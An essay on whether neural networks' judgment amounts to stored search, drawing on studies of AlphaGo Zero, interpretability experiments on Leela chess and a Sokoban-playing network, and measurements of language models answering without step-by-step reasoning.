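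Of the 6,840 puzzle positions that Chessformer had got wrong, one of the best new versions corrected 1,595. It corrected about 41% of the mistakes where the original network had given the right move a probability above 30%. Where that probability was between 5% and 15%, it corrected about 4%, and where it was below 5%, it corrected none of 390. A network that learns from its own moves learns only about the moves it plays, so a good move with a very low probability keeps that low probability. AlphaGo Zero avoids this problem by mixing random noise into the network's probabilities at the start of each search, with a weight of 25%, so that the search sometimes tries moves the network rates as very unlikely. Search is useful in training partly because it finds good moves of this kind.

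Miłosz and colleagues trained a version of the network on puzzle solutions, and it got better at puzzles but lost about 260 rating points. In a match of 1,000 games against the original network, it won 169, drew 101 and lost 730. If judgment were a store of search results, adding correct ones should not have made the network play worse. Training on the puzzles changed how it judged everything else, because the same weights produce every judgment.

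### How much experience does judgment take?

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its first, three-day run and 29 million in its 40-day run. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) estimates that Lee Sedol, the champion who lost to an earlier AlphaGo, has played around 50,000 games in his life. AlphaGo Zero therefore played about 100 times as many games as Lee in the short run and nearly 600 times as many in the long one. Even the imitation stage of the original AlphaGo used 160,000 games, far more than a professional would encounter in a lifetime, according to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*.

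Measured in hours, however, AlphaGo Zero needed much less practice than human experts do. It overtook the version that had beaten Lee after 36 hours. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, describe a survey of 90 members of a Buenos Aires chess club. Those who became masters estimated that they had needed between 3,016 and 23,608 hours of practice. *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* gives a range of 3,000 to 40,000 hours for performers at international level in many fields.

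A rough calculation shows how much less a person searches. If a game of Go lasts 200 moves, the three-day run involved

4,900,000 × 200 × 1,600 ≈ 1.6 trillion simulations,

each of which ends with one new position to evaluate. A chess player who considered five positions every second, the upper end of the usual estimate, would get through about 425 million in 23,608 hours. The program examined more than 3,000 times as many. The calculation mixes two games and is generous to the human player, who spends much of that time reading, resting or looking at the same position.

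People also start a new task with more than a network has. *Building Machines* considers the objection that this makes such comparisons unfair, because a person brings years of other experience and evolution may count as a kind of training too. It accepts that people have a much richer starting point, and argues that machines would need something similar to learn as fast. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, add that people switch between learning by observation and learning by action. Learning by action alone, as AlphaGo Zero does, can find new solutions but often takes a very large number of attempts.

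A Go student also learns from other people. Silver and colleagues note that humanity has built up knowledge of Go from millions of games over thousands of years and condensed it into patterns, proverbs and books. AlphaGo Zero had to rediscover all of this. A professional's judgment may draw on a number of games closer to AlphaGo Zero's millions than to 50,000, most of them played by other people.

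### Could human intuition have the same origin?

*Building Machines* describes how human intuition could come from earlier search. The brain seems to have one system that plans with a model of the world and another that acts quickly on learned values. The planning system could imagine situations, work out what to do, and use the results to train the quick one, perhaps during sleep or quiet rest. This would resemble AlphaGo Zero's loop, in which search results train the network. In one experiment the paper cites, behaviour that at first depended on planning became automatic with training. That supports the general idea, but the task was much simpler than grandmaster chess.

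Hambrick and colleagues quote a summary of two studies by Neil Charness and colleagues, in which time spent studying alone was the best predictor of chess players' tournament performance. Once the researchers accounted for study time, playing more games had no reliable benefit. Studying alone often means choosing a move, analysing the position slowly or looking up the answer, and noticing where the first idea was wrong. AlphaGo Zero's training does much the same. This evidence is only correlational, though, and stronger players may simply enjoy studying more.

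Hours of practice explain only part of a player's skill. In the Buenos Aires survey, practice accounted for 18% of the variance in ratings. Across six chess studies, it accounted for 34% after a correction for unreliable measurements. *Answering research questions without calculating the mean* notes that several players put in more than 20,000 hours without becoming masters. If judgment is stored experience, people differ a great deal in how much judgment they gain from experience. Networks do too. Two designs trained on the same data were 1,200 points apart.

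People and networks learn things in different orders, which is a reason to doubt that their judgment has the same content. In Go, a ladder is a capturing sequence in which the same simple pattern of moves repeats, sometimes all the way across the board. Beginners learn about ladders early, probably because they can find the right answer by patiently stepping through the moves. AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in its training, after many subtler ideas. Ladders are harder for a network that has to judge the whole board at once, because a stone in the far corner can change whether the capture works.

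Some human intuition can't have come from search. The neonatal nurses that Kahneman and Klein describe learned to recognize infections by seeing which infants became ill, with no tree of possible futures to work through. This is closer to how AlphaGo Zero learns its value estimate, from the results of games, than to how it learns its policy, from search visit counts. Human intuition probably draws on earlier calculation, outcomes and what other people say, in proportions that vary with the task.

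### Where a judgment came from and what it is now

The game of Nim shows that knowledge can come from search without being a store of search results. With three piles of up to seven matches each, there are 512 possible positions. Someone could search them all to the end and list those that are lost for the player to move. That list is a store of search results, and it doesn't cover piles of more than seven matches. But the same person might notice a pattern in the lost positions when the pile sizes are written in binary, and derive a formula for identifying them. Although the formula came from the same search as the list, it contains no search results, and it works even for piles of a million matches, which nobody has searched.

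A game-playing network falls somewhere between the list of 512 Nim positions and the Nim formula. It handles new positions of a familiar kind but does worse on rare ones. "Search done in advance" fairly describes how AlphaGo Zero's policy learned, but it is a poor description of what the policy now does, just as "a list of 512 positions" is a poor description of the Nim formula.

On Simon's account, a chess master's recognition began as slow problem solving. So if a network's judgment can't count as intuition because it originated in search, the master's recognition can't either.

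Knowing how a network was trained helps predict its mistakes. Judgment that comes from averaging past results should be worst where there were few results, and a network that learned from one teacher may share that teacher's blind spots. But the training history doesn't show how the network reaches its judgments now, and some of them might still come from search that its layers do as it runs.

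## Does a network without search still look ahead internally?

A chess program's network may still calculate future moves internally when its tree search is turned off. Leela's policy network has 15 layers, so early layers could compute a future move and later layers could use it to choose the current one. To find out whether this happens, researchers have to interfere with the network while it runs.

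Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, did this with positions like one in which White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn can take it. Black's only reply is to take the knight, which opens the file Black's king is on, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The knight move is good only because of the rook move. If the network finds the knight move by looking ahead, it should represent the rook's arrival on h4 while it is still choosing the first move, and disturbing that representation should make the knight move less probable.

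### Looking for a future move

Leela's network keeps a separate list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. At the end, it scores a move using only the activations on the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues therefore guessed that the network would also keep information about future moves on the squares those moves involve. They count each player's turn as one move, so the knight move is the first, Black's capture is the second and the rook move is the third.

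Their main test was activation patching. They ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered board where the knight move no longer works. Then they ran the puzzle again, but replaced the activations on one square at one layer with those from the altered board. If the knight move became less probable, that square held something the network needed at that layer.

Many puzzles are unsuitable for this test because a network could solve them with simple rules of thumb. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and discarded any that a very small chess network could solve or that Leela got wrong, which left about 22,500. They also used the small network to choose the altered boards. An alteration had to ruin the best move for Leela while barely affecting the small network, which excluded obvious changes such as a new pawn attacking the knight's landing square.

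In the early layers, the altered square mattered most, and in the late layers, the first move's landing square did. In between, the third move's landing square became unusually important. Patching it at layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues recorded the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares with no special role. This averaged only 0.55, which would take 50% down to about 37%.

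Jenner and colleagues next tested attention heads, the parts of a layer that pass information between squares. One of Leela's 360 heads, in layer 12, often passes information from the third move's landing square to the first move's, or from h4 to g6 in the example. The head has 4,096 weights in any position, one for each ordered pair of squares, and the researchers set only the weight for this pair to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5, enough to lower its probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

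Other heads follow the way particular pieces move, including 29 for rooks. When the third move was a rook move, the researchers stopped the rook heads from passing information out of the rook's landing square, which should hide what the rook would do from there. They did the same for knights and bishops. In 60% of the puzzles whose solutions went beyond three moves, the log odds fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for a different type of piece had little effect.

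Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe, a small model that predicts a particular fact from a network's activations. It identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy. A probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights reached only 15%, so the first probe was not simply solving the puzzles itself. The patching and attention experiments show that Leela uses this information, which a probe alone cannot establish.

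The evidence comes mostly from sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent replies on the same square as the first move, usually by capturing the piece, compared with 47% before filtering. In the remaining puzzles, the effects were generally much weaker, and zeroing the single weight in layer 12 mattered less than zeroing all the others.

### How far ahead, and along how many lines?

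Search compares several lines of play, so following a single line is not full search. In a post about the paper, Jenner pointed out that a network could follow one promising line and, if it ended badly, fall back on a safe move without comparing lines. Jenner suspected that Leela does compare lines, but had only anecdotal evidence.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same methods to the fifth and seventh moves, the player's own third and fourth. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the choice of first move in most types of puzzle. A probe for the seventh move had low accuracy but still did better than a probe on a random network, so seven moves seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

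The type of puzzle made a large difference. A future move's landing square mattered most when the opponent had just captured the piece the player had previously moved, and least when the future move captured a piece the opponent had just moved. One head in layer 12 was especially important in puzzles that ended in checkmate, while another did more in puzzles that did not.

Cruz also collected 609 puzzles with two good first moves, to each of which Leela gave a probability of about one half. Patching the third move of one line often made the first move of the other line more probable. Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers several lines. It suggests that the network represents both lines, but I don't think it shows that the network compares them. The probabilities of all legal moves add up to one, so anything that makes one move less probable makes others more probable.

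In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined how a newer Leela network handles rival moves. They broke each layer's computation into features, many of which have a recognizable meaning, such as "an opposing rook covers this square". They then removed features one at a time to find those that most affected a given move's probability, and called these the move's reasoning pathway.

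The researchers compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves. On average, the two moves shared about 13 of their 100 features, or 7.05% of all the features that either used. In positions where the network strongly favoured one move, they shared about three, or 1.63%. In those positions, removing a feature changed later features on the same pathway by 67.1% on average, but changed features on the rival move's pathway by only 1.8%.

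Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning. The network does seem to assess its candidate moves largely separately and at the same time. But a network that scored every move by pattern alone could produce the same numbers, because those numbers don't measure how far ahead a pathway looks or whether the network compares the final positions of two lines.

### Could patterns explain all of this?

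*Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a forum post (p.b., 2024), argued that Leela may have no procedure for looking ahead. It may have learned that the knight move tends to work when Black's king is in the corner and a rook can reach the king's file. With more examples, it could learn exceptions, such as when a black knight guards h4. This kind of pattern spans several moves and depends on what happens on h4, so patching that square would disrupt it too.

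On this view, a network that steps through future moves would differ from one that relies on patterns in unfamiliar positions. The first can combine familiar facts in new ways, while the second has to see examples of each exception. To test this, p.b. used composed chess problems, which look unlike ordinary games and have solutions that are meant to be hard to guess. From 193,704 problems on a German website, p.b. removed those with altered rules, incorrect solutions or more than one winning move, leaving 1,895.

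Leela's policy chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the problems. But when it solved a problem that ended in a forced mate, its value estimate for White was only about a 40% chance of winning, whether the mate was short or long, compared with about 30% for mates it failed to solve. A player who had seen the mate would be almost certain of winning. In problems where White was far behind in material, the estimate fell to around zero even when the policy had found the winning move. Longer mates were also easier for the network than shorter ones, the opposite of what we would expect from calculation.

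p.b. concluded from this that deliberate calculation could not account for a substantial part of Leela's strength, but accepted that the network might combine patterns with occasional look-ahead. Jenner replied that the problems were probably so hard that the network often found the first move by luck. The filtering in the original study was meant to exclude such cases.

Leela's low estimates of its winning chances are good evidence that it usually did not detect the mate in these problems. The result about length is less convincing because, as p.b. suggests, composers of short problems may have to put their surprise into the first move. On ordinary forced mates, the related network that Miłosz and colleagues tested did worse as the mates got longer.

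The two sides also disagree less than the titles suggest. Jenner finds it quite plausible that only a small part of Leela's strength comes from look-ahead, and reports in the post that the mechanisms seem much rarer in random positions. The 22,500 puzzles were only 2.5% of the original collection. Jenner also doubts there is a sharp line between a pattern and a procedure. A network might learn the knight sacrifice for one corner, then for both, then for any piece that lands on a square whose defender is pinned, and each step would make the pattern more like a general procedure.

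Cruz's results support this intermediate view. The head in layer 12 responds to similar sequences whether they begin on the first move or the third, so Leela reuses at least one mechanism at different depths. But the mechanism also depends on whether there is a checkmate and which squares the captures happen on, and a general look-ahead procedure would not need to depend on either. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

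### A network that builds its plan in the open

Researchers have seen much more of how a network plans in a simpler game, Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues studied a network that learned from rewards alone, with no tree search to copy. It runs its three layers three times before each step and carries its activations over to the next step.

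A probe could predict where the network would push boxes up to 50 steps later with over 90% accuracy. The researchers could redirect a box in at least one new direction in 82.5% of cases by editing the activations. The plan also improved with time. When the researchers made the network wait six steps before its first move, it solved 4.7% more levels. The network sometimes walked in circles before making a push it could not undo, which gave it some of this extra time. Its plan changed 60% faster during these detours than at other times.

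*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study, explains much of how the network makes its plan. Some of the network's activations form maps of the board, each marking the squares where a box or the player will later move in a certain direction. The network starts a route at each box and another at each target, and extends them one square at a time until they meet. When a route runs into a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so another route can take over. When routes conflict, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

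The researchers identified 59 maps that hold the plan and 37 that do other work. Preventing the 59 plan maps from carrying information between steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to a random 37 of the plan maps reduced it by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other maps. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after the researchers made its route-extending weights 1.4 times as strong, which it could hardly have done by recalling familiar positions.

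Whether this counts as search depends on the definition. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the best. They found no sign that the network assigns a value to each plan, though they had low confidence in this result. The later study found competing routes, but the network seems to select one by activation strength, without following each route to its end and scoring the result.

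The Sokoban network is also relevant to the idea that a network's judgment is stored search, because it learned a procedure resembling search even though no search program produced its training data. However, it can keep working on its plan from one step to the next, while Leela starts again in each position.

### When the right move disappears

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found thousands of positions where Leela does not play the winning move, even though we might expect it to if it can calculate a winning line within a forward pass. They studied the same network as Jenner and colleagues, and read out a move after each layer by setting the contributions of all later layers to zero and feeding the result into the part of the network that chooses moves. They then had these partial networks play a tournament.

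| Moves read out after | Elo |
|---|---|
| The input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1,082 |
| Layer 11 | 1,117 |
| Layer 12 | 1,356 |
| Layer 13 | 1,670 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2,268 |

Strength rises quickly at first, hardly changes between layers 5 and 10, and then more than doubles. This second rise begins around the layer where information about the third move reaches the first move's square. That fits the idea that look-ahead contributes to playing strength, but those layers also do many other things. The earlier layers' low ratings may also understate what they have computed, because their results go to later layers and need not be in a form that the output stage can read.

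In one mate-in-two puzzle, the read-out favoured queen moves before the first layer, then simple captures, then checks by layer 9, and a quiet rook move at layer 12. Only the full network chose the winning knight sacrifice. In other puzzles, the right move ranked first in a middle layer but then dropped from first place. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of them, and 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. They kept a forgotten puzzle only if the network gave every later move of the solution a probability above 50% after the moves before it.

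These are mostly attacking positions. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of them, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. Nearly half end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

Look-ahead still raised the probability of the right move in the forgotten puzzles, but something else outweighed it. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on these puzzles to test whether look-ahead fails there and the middle layers find the right move by luck. The third move's landing square was again unusually important, and a probe could identify it with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Zeroing the single weight in layer 12 again reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases. In one puzzle, the winning move's probability fell from 5.8% to 1.0%.

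In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network estimates a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move it chose. The researchers got these estimates by playing each move and running the network on the new position. Looking one ply ahead from outside would therefore usually correct the mistake, but the result does not show that this evaluation was already available while the policy was choosing.

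Sandmann and colleagues suspected a preference for safe play, in the chess sense of guarding the king and avoiding threats. They measured this preference at each layer with

Δc = Σ π(m) · Δc(m),

where π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m, and Δc(m) is how much that move changes a quantity such as king safety, as scored by an older version of Stockfish. Suppose a quiet move improves king safety by 20 points and a sacrifice reduces it by 30. A layer that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has a preference of 14 − 9 = +5. With the probabilities reversed, it would be −15. The early and middle layers favoured attack, and the late layers gave increasing weight to safety.

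To test whether this shift causes the mistakes, the researchers added a fixed set of numbers to the network's activations at layer 13, chosen to make it give less weight to the opponent's threats. The steered network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On the 10,000 puzzles that Ruoss and colleagues used, its score rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. It solved 519 puzzles that it had missed before steering and failed 129 that it had solved.

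Some of this improvement probably comes from bolder play rather than recovered solutions, since puzzles reward bold moves. In the 10,000-puzzle set, the steered network solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but it also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. The difference between these figures is better evidence of suppressed solutions than the 71.7% alone.

Leela's final output on the forgotten puzzles departs from the tree search it learned to copy. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the puzzles with its original settings, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. In 77.5% of cases, the network's second-to-last layer was closer to the search result than its final output was. Caution is probably right in most of the positions that Leela trained on, and the habit carries over to rare positions where it is wrong.

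Overall, the last layer makes the network much stronger. It adds 598 Elo points, which means that the network without it could expect only about 0.03 points per game against the full network. Although the layer discards some winning sacrifices, it presumably also rejects many unsound ones.

Lin and colleagues found a similar conflict in the newer Leela network. In one position, White can checkmate in one move by taking a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. When they removed the feature that detects White's own pawn on g2, which has no part in the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 90.6%. They attribute the mistake to too much weight on defence. This is a single case. Sandmann and colleagues also steered and patched only one network, although they found forgotten puzzles in several others.

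### Intuition with some calculation inside

Leela's look-ahead covers a few moves and works best in certain kinds of position. It competes with general preferences about good play, which can override it even when it is correct. Partial look-ahead like this can still be useful, whereas Dreyfus assumed that unconscious counting would be either complete or no help.

Switching off the tree search therefore doesn't isolate recognition, because the network still calculates internally. Leela's rating without search includes whatever its layers calculate, and the puzzle experiments don't measure how many of its Elo points come from that calculation. Human blitz ratings also mix recognition with calculation, but researchers can inspect the network and interrupt its calculation.

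A forward pass still counts as intuition in the behavioural sense, because the network performs well without external search. Whether it counts under Simon's definition of intuition as recognition is less clear and may depend on the position. A quiet position may need only learned patterns, but for the knight sacrifice on g6, the network uses information about a later rook move.

The forgotten puzzles also make it harder to infer an inability from a mistake, such as concluding from a missed mate in two that Leela cannot look two moves ahead without search. In many of these puzzles, the network had represented the winning line and used it, but its preference for safety was stronger.

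## How much can language models do without reasoning step by step?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, running a forward pass for each and using its previous output as input. A model that has to answer immediately is much like a chess network playing without tree search. A model that first writes a chain of thought (intermediate reasoning) gets another forward pass for every token and can build on what it has already written.

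Researchers can therefore run a similar experiment on language models by forbidding the chain of thought and measuring how much worse the model performs. This is harder to do cleanly than in chess. When a tester turned off Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the model barely did worse. It had access to a Python tool and wrote its reasoning as long comments in the code.

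### When is a chain of thought a search?

A chain of thought may or may not involve search. One competition problem used in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2025) can be solved in several steps without comparing alternatives. The task is to count the ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The first tentacle has seven possible partners, the next free one has five, then three, then one, so the answer is 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 105.

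The other problem asks how many three-digit palindromes are multiples of 11. A solver can find them with a small search, trying each first digit from 1 to 9 and looking for a middle digit that works. This gives 121, 242, 363, 484, 616, 737, 858 and 979. No middle digit works when the first digit is 5, so the answer is eight. When Opus 4.5 answered immediately, it solved the octopus problem but got this one wrong.

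Even when a chain of thought searches, it works differently from the tree search in AlphaGo. A tree search keeps a separate record for every line of play and regularly returns to the most promising one. A chain of thought is a single run of text. The model can backtrack by writing that an approach has failed and starting another, but it need not score the alternatives or go back to the best, and the failed attempt stays in its context. However, a chain of thought doesn't need a list of legal moves, so the model can introduce a variable, check a special case or decide that it has misread the question.

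### What can a fixed number of layers compute?

Each layer of a network works on the output of the layer before. A network can do many things in parallel, but one with 100 layers can do only about 100 steps that each depend on the last. Writing out intermediate steps lets the network exceed this limit, because each token carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom one. With 1,000 tokens, the same network can pass a result through as many as 100,000 layers.

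Theorists describe the limit on a single pass with a class of circuits called TC⁰. These circuits are built from simple logic gates and gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on. The number of gates may grow moderately with the length of the input, but the number of layers stays fixed. *Let Me Think!* (2025) reports the central result that such circuits can approximate any fixed-depth transformer extremely closely. So if a problem is too hard for TC⁰, a fixed-depth transformer cannot solve it in one pass at every input length.

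Deciding whether a route exists between two towns on a road map is likely an example of a problem that language models can't solve for maps of every size without reasoning step by step. One method starts with all pairs of towns that are one road apart, combines them to find pairs up to two roads apart, and keeps doubling the distance. Ten rounds cover routes of up to 1,024 roads. The number of rounds grows slowly as routes get longer, but a model has a fixed number of layers, so long enough routes need more rounds than it can carry out.

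*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer can solve this problem if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Widening a fixed-depth network instead would probably require width that grows faster than any polynomial. A chain of thought of only logarithmic length doesn't get a fixed-depth transformer beyond TC⁰ either, but longer chains do. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that a transformer writing T steps can solve anything that a circuit with T gates can, roughly by working out one gate at a time and writing down each result.

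These limits assume that TC⁰ circuits can't solve problems like the road map, but nobody had proved this when the papers appeared. AI systems settled several well-known conjectures in complexity theory in autumn 2026, so the assumption may soon be proved. None of the results discussed in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) settles whether TC⁰ circuits can solve the road-map problem. Those results include VP ≠ VNP (an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP) and the exact exponent of matrix multiplication.

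The theoretical limits on transformers can also be overstated. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes transformers as provably unable, at any scale, to compute parity (whether a string contains an odd number of ones). The theorem it cites applies to a simplified kind of attention, and extends to the ordinary kind only under further assumptions. TC⁰ circuits can compute parity because they can count. The Nim formula needs only the parity of each column, so the TC⁰ limit does not rule out perfect Nim play in a single pass.

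The theorems are about inputs that grow without end while the network stays the same. They don't predict where a particular network with 100 layers will fail, and ten rounds of doubling are already enough to cover a large map. But if the assumption holds, judgment and step-by-step work are not fully interchangeable, because for some problems no practical amount of extra width can replace sequential steps. Dreyfus argued roughly the reverse, that step-by-step work can't replace intuition.

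### Mathematics at a glance

Greenblatt measured how much mathematics models can do when they have to answer immediately. The test had 907 fairly easy competition problems, about 600 of them from an American middle-school contest. Each model saw ten solved examples and then had to give a number with no words before it.

The choice of problems matters because a model may remember the answers. On several better-known problem sets, Opus 4.5 scored 80–90% without reasoning, and did as well on the hard problems as on the easy ones. Greenblatt took this as a sign of memorization and discarded those sets. On the 907 problems, accuracy fell as difficulty rose.

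| Model | Year | Problem shown once | Problem repeated five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 10.9% | 11.4% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 16.6% | 16.5% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 2024 | 19.2% | 21.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | 27.0% | 31.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 45.2% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 47.1% | 53.7% |

Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the problems when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, and half as many when it could write none. Scores without written reasoning have risen steeply but unevenly. GPT-5.2 came out after Opus 4 but scored ten points lower, which suggests that release date alone doesn't determine how well a model answers without reasoning step by step.

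Without step-by-step reasoning, but with each problem repeated in the prompt, Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems that it estimated would take a strong high-school competitor three to four minutes. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) quotes an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that with reasoning and tools Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take people 4 hours and 50 minutes. That is roughly 80 times as long, but the ratio is only suggestive, because METR tests mostly software work and compares models with professionals.

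Meaningless filler helps nearly as much as repeating the problem. Counting from 1 to 300 before the answer raised Opus 4.5's score to 51%, as did 300 words of dummy Latin. A reader suggested that the instructions might make the model try harder, so Greenblatt told it to expect filler and then gave it none. It scored 45.8%, about the same as with no help, so the extra tokens themselves made the difference.

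Each filler token gives the network another column of computation, and the final column can read partial results from the earlier ones. But every column has the same number of layers, and filler doesn't carry a result back to the first layer as a written step would. Filler therefore lets the model do more computation in parallel, but not more steps in sequence. AlphaGo's policy network gained very little from running eight times per move, but that experiment only averaged finished answers, whereas filler columns can use partial results from one another.

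These scores fit the idea that judgment and search are interchangeable. Better networks solve more problems without written steps, and writing out the steps closes most of the remaining gap. Stored search may also explain part of the improvement. Greenblatt thinks the models' training data probably included most of these problems, usually without the answers beside them. The problems may also closely resemble others whose solutions were in the training data.

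### Recalling one fact by way of another

It is hard to tell how many steps a model took to answer a math problem. The number of steps is easier to control with questions that chain facts together. For example, answering "What element has the atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" requires first recalling that Nikola Tesla died at 86, then that element 86 is radon. Researchers call this a two-hop question.

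A model can answer a two-step question correctly without taking both steps. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might guess the answer, the United States, because her name so often appears near it. The researchers therefore removed any question where the name it gave and the answer might have appeared together in training.

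In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) built a new set of questions from unrelated facts, such as ages at death, Nobel Prize winners and the order in which states joined the Union. A model that always gave the most common answer would score below 5%.

| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
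| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

GPT-4 scored 9.7% on two-hop questions and 3.9% on three-hop questions. No model did noticeably better than chance on four-hop questions. The Gemini figures are somewhat uncertain because the model's reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt wrote the start of Gemini's answers and counted any response that contained reasoning as wrong. He estimated a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had seriously inflated the scores.

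Opus 4.5, which did worse than Opus 4 on these questions, got 99.7% of the individual hops right when asked about them separately, so missing facts do not explain the models' failures. With reasoning, Opus 4.5 answered 96.8% of the full questions correctly.

Whether the steps depend on each other matters more than how many there are. Opus 4.5 could add two recalled numbers, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which Euler died, 85.7% of the time. When it had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, its score fell to 7.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 89.0% to 36.0%. A model can look up the two numbers at the same time, but it needs their sum before it can look up the element. Gemini also estimated longer sums surprisingly well. When it had to recall and add six numbers, with a typical total of about 288, it came within 10 of the right answer three times out of four.

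However, the models can take several steps in one pass if they don't have to recall the facts from memory. Greenblatt put tables in the prompt that listed every possible answer to each hop, and repeated the problem and the tables. Opus 4.5 then answered all two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, and over 75% of four-hop questions. This suggests that recalling facts is the bottleneck. A plausible explanation is that a network stores a fact in particular layers, and the pass may already be beyond those layers by the time the network has computed which fact it needs.

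*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a pattern that fits this explanation. Its models failed when the second hop was unlike those in their training data, even though they had learned both facts. To fix this, the paper proposes looping the network, so that it runs the same layers again and can use the information stored in them on a later pass.

Even connecting two facts given in the prompt seems to require a large model. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested this with people's birth years. Every model was right at least 99.1% of the time when asked directly for a year. When the answer required going through another person, only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%, and most models scored close to chance. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of the larger models' advantage.

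The stored-search hypothesis predicts that a model will have trouble connecting facts it has never seen together. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) tested this by teaching GPT-4o and a smaller model invented facts. As predicted, the models couldn't combine two invented facts without writing anything down. But they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. No text in their original training could have contained that answer, so they must have worked it out during the forward pass.

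Most of these measurements include no models newer than late 2025. Newer models are much stronger overall, and the improvement from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro gives no reason to think three hops is a permanent limit.

### Training a model to judge at once

Developers can also train models directly to make judgments without reasoning step by step. In *Bongard*, Ding, Jin and Ji (2026) present a model that reads a situation and assigns a probability to each possible answer to a question, without writing any text. They describe machine intuition as an independent capability. On DecisionBench, a set of 23,900 decisions, their model was right 78.05% of the time and ranked fourth of 61 systems. It processes a short request in 36 milliseconds.

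Bongard's training suggests that its judgment comes only partly from search. In the last stage, the researchers tried out the possible actions in simulated environments, recorded what each led to, and trained the model to predict the outcomes. This raised its accuracy on a fixed set of such problems from 50.6% to 64.8%. That stage is close to stored search, because the model learns from alternatives that something else explored. Earlier, without using search, the researchers had trained it to treat different wordings of the same question alike, which raised its accuracy on new wordings from 75.7% to 85.9%. Bongard shows that developers can train judgment separately from step-by-step reasoning, though such reasoning might still reach the same answers more slowly.

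### When does more reasoning help?

Developers now let users choose how long a model reasons. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* compared 11 combinations of model and reasoning setting from the two 2026 releases. Both models did best at the maximum setting, with index scores of 66 for Fable 5.1 and 61 for GPT-5.6 Sol. More reasoning generally raises accuracy in mathematics, science and programming, but the gains shrink once a model's answer stops changing. Comparisons between short and long token limits can also mislead. A single answer can use tens of thousands of tokens, and a model that runs out halfway may score zero on a problem it could already have answered.

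The effect of extra computation depends on whether it goes into one long chain or many short ones. *Let Me Think!* describes road-map problems on which one long chain can do as well as exponentially many short ones. A short chain ends before the model has found the route, so the model has to guess, and taking a vote among guesses adds little. This is further evidence that the steps themselves matter, apart from the computation they use.

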